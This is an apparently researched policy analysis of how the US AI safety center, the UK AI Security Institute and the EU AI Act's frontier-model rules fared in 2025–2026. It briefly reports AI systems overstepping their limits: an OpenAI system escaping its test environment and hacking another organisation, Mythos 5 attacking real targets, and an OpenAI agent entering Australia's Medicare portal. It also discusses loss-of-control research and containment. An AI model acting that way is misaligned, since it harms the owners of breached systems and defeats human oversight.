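The Kimi K3 report is also evidence that voluntary access still worked in July 2026, even though the center could no longer announce the agreements behind it. The testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards disabled, which they could hardly have done without the developers' help.

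Members of Congress from both parties objected to the halt. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates the lawmakers' questions to August. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, partly so that American businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese models.

### Money, staff and influence

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the annual total to about $15 million. The loan explains why some journalists put the UK institute's budget at nearly six times the center's and others at eight times. The center could lose a third of its annual funding when the loan runs out.

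Gold puts the staff at roughly 30, about a third of the UK institute's. The staff includes, or recently included, some of the strongest technical people in Washington. In July, Transformer described Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety. In August, CNN called him its former senior technical adviser, so he apparently left in between.

The center's expertise has had little effect on the government's biggest decisions about AI. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after the center had tested the model in question. But Transformer found that the center had only a minor role, and that the outcome depended mostly on a contest between senior officials and business leaders.

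The center's effect on developers is harder to see than it was in 2025, when OpenAI credited it with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the center. This suggests that the center contributed less, but it may have given the companies findings they couldn't publish, such as classified results.

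### The second renaming and the White House

The third name came from a change of vocabulary across the government. Trump announced in September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that he also backed industry self-regulation and pledged to keep America's lead over China at the same time. Other agencies, including the Pentagon, adopted the term, although some of the experts in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) consider it more aspirational than accurate.

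The second renaming left the center's list of tasks essentially the same, so it matters much less than the first, even though "Super Intelligence" is the more striking change.

A less public change that autumn may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, and its statement instead mentioned a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

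None of the four measures of durability captures independence well. The center could keep its legal basis, budget and tests while the White House decided which findings were made public. An informal arrangement is also harder to challenge than a formal one, because there is no written order for Congress or a court to review. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, but it had already stopped the center from announcing its agreements and told it to pause its reports.

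### The administration's case and its critics

The administration has a good argument for involving the NSA. The agency knows more about cyberattacks than a standards institute does, and it can compare a model's abilities with those of foreign hackers. Even Budd, who wanted the center to keep publishing, praised the NSA's expertise and asked for the two organizations to work together.

Officials also argue that a voluntary system can adapt to a technology that changes every few months, while fixed rules could soon be out of date. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared AI reviews to drug approval, then had to clarify that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Sacks thought the larger danger lay outside the American companies. In May he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, in which case delaying American releases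 would achieve little. He wanted the government to use those months to strengthen its defences.

Their reasons for the pause in publishing are less clear. The Journal reported that it came amid growing worry that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker might learn from detailed results which model to use and for what, but the center could leave out the details. Its report on Kimi K3 included scores but no instructions, and the UK institute publishes similar results for American models.

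Some critics object mainly to the lack of a settled policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation, and openness to outside interests make it hard to trust the administration's oversight. Gold found that some officials wanted the NSA to run the tests, while others said that only the center had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Much of the industry also wanted the center to be its main point of contact, and OpenAI called for strengthening the center the week Trump signed the order.

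The critics are probably right about publication, but probably wrong if they want the center to do everything. It would be reasonable to leave classified cyber tests with the NSA and give the center the money and freedom to cover the rest in public. The administration has left the classified tests with the NSA but has not given the center that money and freedom.

### Attempts to write the center into law

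Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to give the center a statutory basis. The House Science Committee approved his AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

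An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even if it appropriated the full amount, the total over six years would be $120 million, about what the UK institute spends in eighteen months. Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment. House rules barred the committee from going above $20 million, according to Transformer.

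The bill would make the center much harder to close. It would not let the center require an unwilling developer to provide a model, but it would commission a study of whether the center should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. The bill would have prevented few of the events of 2026. Unless Congress wrote rules against each action, a president could still replace the director of a statutory center, give the NSA the lead on cyber testing, and delay reports.

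Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the center, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. This would give the center a small regulatory role, though more over the auditors than the developers. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Democrats' opposition to that provision had nearly stopped the draft by July.

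The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a separate bill. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment. In July, an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation.

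Neither the Obernolte bill nor the FRONTIER Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again. Until a bill passes, the center's yearly appropriation is the closest thing it has to recognition from Congress.

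## What happened to the British institute after its change of name?

The UK institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work in February 2025. It kept studying how people could lose control of AI systems, and probably does more of this now than before. It has since survived a change of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department, without a statutory basis. As of December 2026 it still can't require a developer to hand over a model, although a bill in Parliament may give ministers some power of that kind.

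### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research arm). It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

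Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Most of it did not, but in 2023 ministers had listed bias and disinformation among the first things the institute would test for. No other part of government seems to have taken over the work on bias. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the British rules as "patchy and confused", with many regulators each dealing with some harms and nobody co-ordinating them.

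The word "security" also gave reason to fear that loss of control would be the next subject the institute dropped. The government had previously understood AI safety as preventing harm from AI "whether accidental or deliberate", according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). Security work usually assumes an attacker, but a model that slips out of its developer's control may have no attacker behind it.

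### Did the work on loss of control shrink?

Early signs suggested that the institute's safety research would continue. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, three months after the renaming, listed autonomous systems among the risks to study and included research on alignment and on control (keeping a model safe even if alignment fails). In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic.

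In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute*. She listed the institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems", but made no commitment on regulation.

The institute's work in 2026 is better evidence than its list of subjects, since a subject can stay on a list after the work has stopped. Its October investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during a test was research on loss of control. The directors' letter to the Prime Minister in November was almost entirely about the same risk. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that, unless something changes, AI could improve too quickly for people to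 supervise and control it.

They added that they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

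The AI Security Institute has also studied manipulation, publishing a paper in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject fairly close to the disinformation work that ministers had planned in 2023. Since the renaming, it has therefore worked on all four risks that the EU's code of practice makes compulsory, whereas the US center's list of tasks clearly covers only two.

Some evidence points the other way. The institute doesn't appear to publish how it divides its staff and money between misuse and loss of control, so outsiders can't check whether the share for loss of control has grown. Much of its best-known work in 2026 was on hacking, including a comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven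 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute may also have increased its work on loss of control more because of events than because of any decision by ministers. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into real systems during tests, and a testing body could hardly have ignored that. If the incidents stopped, a minister who thought the subject speculative could remove it from the list as easily as Kyle removed bias.

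On balance, the institute's work on loss of control seems to have held steady in 2025 and grown in 2026. The fear that the renaming would end this work was reasonable at the time but has so far proved wrong.

### Staff, money and new jobs

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the institute has "more than 100 technical specialists". That is roughly the size that the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter wanted for the AI Office's safety unit. The figure is a minimum at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the institute has grown since it was renamed.

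The government is providing new money, but it is hard to say how much of it the institute will get. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the 2026 Budget provided £500 million on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The £500 million has to pay for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so a government that wanted quick results could spend most of it on hospitals' computer systems.

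Ministers have given the institute more to do. It is helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and it is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In October it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

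Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they consider the institute's most critical asset. But they would also like the institute to help British testing firms become trusted providers, which would go beyond its remit as a research body, and to take on at least one big research subject, such as how to verify developers' claims about their models. The warning seems more persuasive than the proposals, because an institute with a little over 100 specialists can't do all of this and still test every major model before release.

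Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She stayed on as vice-chair, so her move looks quite different from the departures at the US center.

### The law that never came

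Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the new government set out its plans for legislation in its first King's Speech, where it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

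In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. If Parliament had passed the bill, the institute would have had a legal basis and a right to see models.

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill around the end of 2024, but they kept putting it off. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that the government was reluctant to make the country less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June 2025 ministers had dropped the short bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright and come at least a year later. That bill has not appeared either. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, and the proposal for compulsory testing lapsed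 too.

The institute kept its remit through the political changes of 2025, but the plan to give it powers was dropped. Because the institute lacked those powers, British ministers had to rely on diplomacy when the White House had new models withheld from it in September 2026.

Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked on the problem with the developers and the US government at events including the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By 12 October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

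### A new prime minister and a new department

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. On 22 July his government announced it was breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since its founding. A British prime minister can create and abolish departments without a vote in Parliament. A body that exists only because a department set it up is very vulnerable when that department is broken up.

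When its department was abolished, the institute moved intact to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy moved with it, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that some other parts of the old department still had not been given a new one, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

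The move brought the institute closer to the centre of government. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, and in November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The US center has also moved closer to its head of government and has stopped publishing, but the British institute has so far continued to publish. Burnham received the directors' letter on 29 November, read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon.

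That is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the institute is independent, because the letter supported a policy that Burnham was about to announce. A finding that embarrassed him would be a better test, but he could presumably ask the institute to delay it.

Support from both main parties probably explains the institute's survival better than anything in its constitution. A Conservative government founded it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credits the Conservative Rishi Sunak with creating "a global asset". A future government that saw less use for the institute could close it as easily as the current one moved it.

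### The turn towards powers

In September 2026 the government was still avoiding legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later, at the Labour Party conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

He argued there that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build one and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that is different from a ban. A bigger weakness in the argument is that people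 in Britain mostly use models trained abroad. A ban on training in Britain would not affect the models the institute tests.

The government changed course within weeks. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI. They had originally written the bill to tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres and IT contractors, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

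On 19 October the government tabled a new clause, and accounts of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and set the detailed rules later through secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament can usually only accept or reject.

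Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. In her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and penalise companies that refused.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the clause leaves the detail to later rules, which could be modest or sweeping. Smith gives an example of how the clause could apply to a developer. If an energy company uses an AI model, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service.

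The clause might not cover an unreleased model, which has no customers, unless its developer already counted as a critical supplier because of an earlier model. It could therefore leave out the pre-release testing that the institute cares most about. A cyber security law is also an awkward basis for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The power would belong to the government, so ministers would presumably decide whether the institute did the testing.

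Smith's main complaint is that Parliament would have too little time to scrutinise the clause. The government added it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to debate it. Her objection is fair, because ministers had gone two years without writing an AI bill and then gave Parliament a week to consider powers over the whole industry.

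Her other argument is that Britain depends on foreign models, which regulation already delays. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so compulsory testing can't have caused the UK's 7%. The difference of four percentage points roughly indicates how much EU rules add, and privacy and competition law probably account for part of it.

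Industry reactions to the October plans were mixed. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that compulsory incident reporting would depend on how the rules define "frontier" and "incident". She also pointed out that companies often discover such incidents months later. A 24-hour deadline is of little use when a company hasn't noticed the incident. For example, it took months for anyone to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

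The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised another amendment, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. The bill therefore had at least one stage left at which it could be changed.

### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same question in October. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials.

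The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, praised the institute's work as "invaluable". But it pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

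The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework. The EU has filled some of them.

| Gap in Britain, according to the committee | Position under the EU's AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Companies set their own thresholds |
| Legal power to get access to models | The Commission has it |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
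| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Lawyers disagree about models that a company uses only internally |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies normally report by release day, and nobody has to approve the report |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents |
| Power to restrict or stop a model | The Commission has it |
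| Safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as open weights | The general duty to reduce systemic risk applies |
| Liability and redress | Mostly a matter for other laws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law applies, and the AI Office has an anonymous channel |

Britain could get legal access and a power to stop models by copying the EU. But that wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because the EU has largely left that question to the companies. The committee thinks the government should decide this, informed by research and accountable to Parliament.

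The same reasoning supports having a regulator separate from the institute. The institute could go on testing models while the regulator decided what companies had to do about the results. One of the two would still need a legal right to see the models.

The committee thought one new law would not be enough, and recommended combining targeted regulation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. This is an ambitious program for a government that had failed for two years to produce a short bill. Statutory access looks like the easiest part to do first, because ministers had planned it in 2024 and the institute already has staff who can do the testing.

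### The government's answer so far

Burnham gave a first answer on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked him about AI that improves itself. Burnham replied with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027:

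- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne said that these principles echoed many of his committee's own, which is especially true of the second and third. But principles for an international agreement don't oblige companies in Britain to do anything. The same day, the Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had asked AI companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He was still asking for their cooperation, although his government had tabled a clause to inspect developers six weeks earlier.

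The government normally has two months to reply formally to a Commons committee, which here means until mid-January 2027. It will have to address statutory access directly in its reply.

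## How did the EU mandate fare under the same political pressure?

The EU made several concessions, but it left its rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, the code of practice's drafters shortened its list of compulsory risks, and Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by a year or more. Model providers' duties still took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later, both as originally scheduled.

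Most of what the EU postponed concerned "high-risk" systems, so it had little direct effect on the AI Office's work on systemic risk. A high-risk system is one that people use in a sensitive setting, such as software that screens CVs or assesses loan applications, and the model inside it can be quite weak. Systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### The turn to competitiveness

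Political support in Brussels for simpler regulation was growing before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's economy that listed the AI Act among the burdens on its technology companies. Two months later EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has proposed ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025 to simplify existing laws, including the AI Act, on subjects from farming to defence.

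American pressure added to this. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised the EU's laws on online platforms and privacy. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised less red tape in her own speech there.

The same day, the Commission published a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of an agreement. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, denied that it was responding to Washington. She may well have been right, since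 officials must have drafted the programme before Vance spoke.

The withdrawal was a loss for people harmed by AI, but it did not reduce the AI Office's powers. The directive was only a proposal, which the Commission could withdraw by itself, and it would not have given the Office any new powers.

### What Washington and the companies objected to

In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft code of practice. In August, days after the US and EU published a trade deal, Trump repeated the tariff threat and added possible limits on chip exports. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that they should rebalance their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

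The Commission answered publicly that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. American complaints were mostly about digital taxes and the laws on platforms and competition, so the AI Act was seldom the main target. The letter about the code was the most direct American attack on the EU's work on frontier models.

Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

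Meta's objection to the code's scope had some merit. For example, the code normally requires outside evaluators, which Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention. But the code is voluntary, so Meta didn't have to sign it.

European companies worried less about frontier models than about the number of rules and the order in which they arrived. Many buy AI models and build them into cars, medical devices or factory equipment. They faced having to prepare for the high-risk rules before the technical standards explaining how to comply were finished. The complaint was fair, and the Commission later gave it as its own reason for a delay.

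### How the code changed between drafts

The independent experts published three drafts of the code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text in July. Companies lobbied throughout, and the model providers had their own workshops with the drafters. The table compares the first draft with the published code.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Published code, July 2025 | Effect |
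|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | Six: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research | Four: the last two are no longer on the list | Weaker |
| Outside evaluation | Where appropriate | Required before release, with exceptions | Stronger |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay", as in the Act | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stronger |

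Discrimination was still on the compulsory list in December. The drafters moved it to an optional second list in March, and the final text restored only a little of what civil-society groups had lost.

The removal of automated AI research as a separate risk attracted less protest and may matter more for frontier risk. The published code still names it among the capabilities that can create a systemic risk, so companies can't ignore it. But they no longer have to assess it separately, with its own tiers and safeguards. The UK institute's directors have since raised the same danger in their letter to the Prime Minister.

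By contrast, the drafters strengthened the provisions on outside evaluation while the American government and the largest developers were attacking the code. By March 2025 the drafters had turned a loose commitment into a requirement to obtain an outside assessment before release, unless an exception applied.

The pressure seems to have narrowed the code's range of subjects more than it weakened the safety work on the subjects that remained. Lobbying probably doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because the Act's definition of systemic risk also gave the drafters a legal reason for it.

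### A late code and a call for a two-year pause

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The drafters published it ten weeks late, on 10 July, which left companies 23 days before their duties began on 2 August. The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate.

The Commission was not certain to keep to the August date. In May a spokesperson told Table.Briefings that the rules for general-purpose models would start on time, but that "all options are currently open" for simplifying the Act (*Commission on the AI Act*, 2025).

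On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. In their letter, they complained of unclear and overlapping regulation and argued that a delay would give companies time to prepare and legislators time to simplify the rules. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, didn't sign because he thought the letter didn't go far enough.

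The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, even though the guidance on those duties was late.

The Commission could be firm partly because the Act phased in enforcement. It could not fine providers for another year, and it told companies that signed the code that it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they didn't carry out every commitment immediately. The Act also allowed it to write common rules itself if the code wasn't ready by August. Mistral, which had asked for the pause, announced within days of the code's publication that it would sign.

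### From proposal to law in eight months

The high-risk rules, which were not yet in force, fared worse. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in applying them. He thought the rules already in force had arrived without serious trouble, noting that most major developers had signed codes of practice and that guidelines had made their responsibilities clearer.

Virkkunen promised "targeted amendments" to the Act in an interview with Kroet (2025), *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*. A week later, on 19 November, the European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Commission said a delay was needed because standards and guidance were missing and member states had been slow to appoint their supervisory authorities. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered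 the amendments technical.

In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch criticised the Commission's approach as "deregulate to accelerate" and expected it to harm consumers, for example when a biased model denied them a loan. Two lobbying watchdogs quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* complained that the organisers of one Commission consultation meeting had used an electronic poll to ask a room full of industry representatives which rules were unnecessarily burdensome.

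Parliament's main change to the timetable was to make it more predictable. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, or in December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, the committees thought this would leave businesses unsure when the rules would apply and insisted on fixed dates. The final law set the start at those latest dates, so the rules can't begin earlier even if the standards are ready.

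The hardest fight was over industrial AI. Parliament's negotiators wanted to take machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products out of the Act, according to Caroli (2026) in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. They argued that product-safety laws already covered these products and that a second set of rules would duplicate work. Most member states disagreed. But the German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments and the Commission in person, and the talks broke down at the end of April.

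Negotiators reached a deal on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May 2026. It removed machinery, one of twelve product sectors, from the AI Act's direct control, but the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote on 16 June as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the deal on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun.

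### What moved and what stayed

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
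| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The 16-month delay for high-risk uses can last much longer for some products. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital-rights groups, points out that a system on the market before the new deadline can escape the full rules unless its provider changes it substantially. A company that sells software for screening job applicants therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

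The new ban shows that the same process could also tighten the Act. The Commission hadn't proposed it, but Parliament and the member states added it after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced huge numbers of sexual deepfakes. Caroli writes that the left in Parliament used its political capital on the ban, which let the right concentrate on relief for industry.

The European Parliament and Council did not change the classification rules, providers' duties, investigative powers or fines for frontier models, but they made one small change to the code's legal position. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act that gives it general validity across the EU, and now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. This settles an earlier disagreement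 about what signatories gain and removes one way of making the code's content binding on companies that refuse to sign.

### More work for the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus also gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose developer or another company in the same group also made the underlying model. The Office is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

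The Office has powers over these systems that the Commission lacks over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. They can also order a company to keep its data. The Office can fine a company solely for breaking a binding commitment, but it is doubtful whether the Commission could do so in a case about a model.

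The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For the provider with €50 billion in turnover from the earlier example, the maximum would be

0.05 × (€50 billion ÷ 365) = about €6.8 million a day.

If that provider kept inspectors away from its chatbot for a month, it could owe about €205 million in daily charges on top of any fine. If it refused access to the model behind the chatbot, the Commission could fine it but has no clear power to add daily charges.

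This difference makes little sense in terms of risk, since the dangerous capabilities are in the model. It probably arose because legislators wrote the two sets of powers at different times. The Office may be able to narrow the gap in practice. It can use what it collects in a case about a system "only for the purpose of this Regulation", but the Regulation includes the duties on models, so documents found while investigating a chatbot could help in a case about the model inside it.

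Officials have to tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and they can enter only premises in the EU. Because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, an inspection before then would have to concern something like a banned practice or missing labels on AI-generated content. The company could object that the stated purpose was a pretext if the inspectors asked mainly about its tests for biological weapons.

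The Commission is still writing the procedures for these cases. In October 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described a draft whose time limits for fines are much the same as those in cases about models. The draft would let companies see the Office's file only through outside advisers.

The new tasks could take staff away from work on frontier models. The European Commission estimated that its original proposal would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, of whom it could find 15 by moving existing employees. That left 38 posts to fund, in an Office of a little over 125 people. The final law calls for "adequate resources" but gives no number. It also sets deadlines for some of the new work. For example, when a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Testing a frontier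 model has no such deadline, so a short-staffed manager might handle these requests first. In May 2026, Christoph warned that the extra responsibilities would add to an existing shortage.

On the other hand, the Office will learn a good deal about how models behave in use by supervising the products that run on them. Companies also can't exploit disagreements between national authorities and the Office if one body supervises both a model and the chatbot built on it. If the Commission fills the posts, the expansion could well help the Office's work on frontier risk.

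### Why did the rules for models survive?

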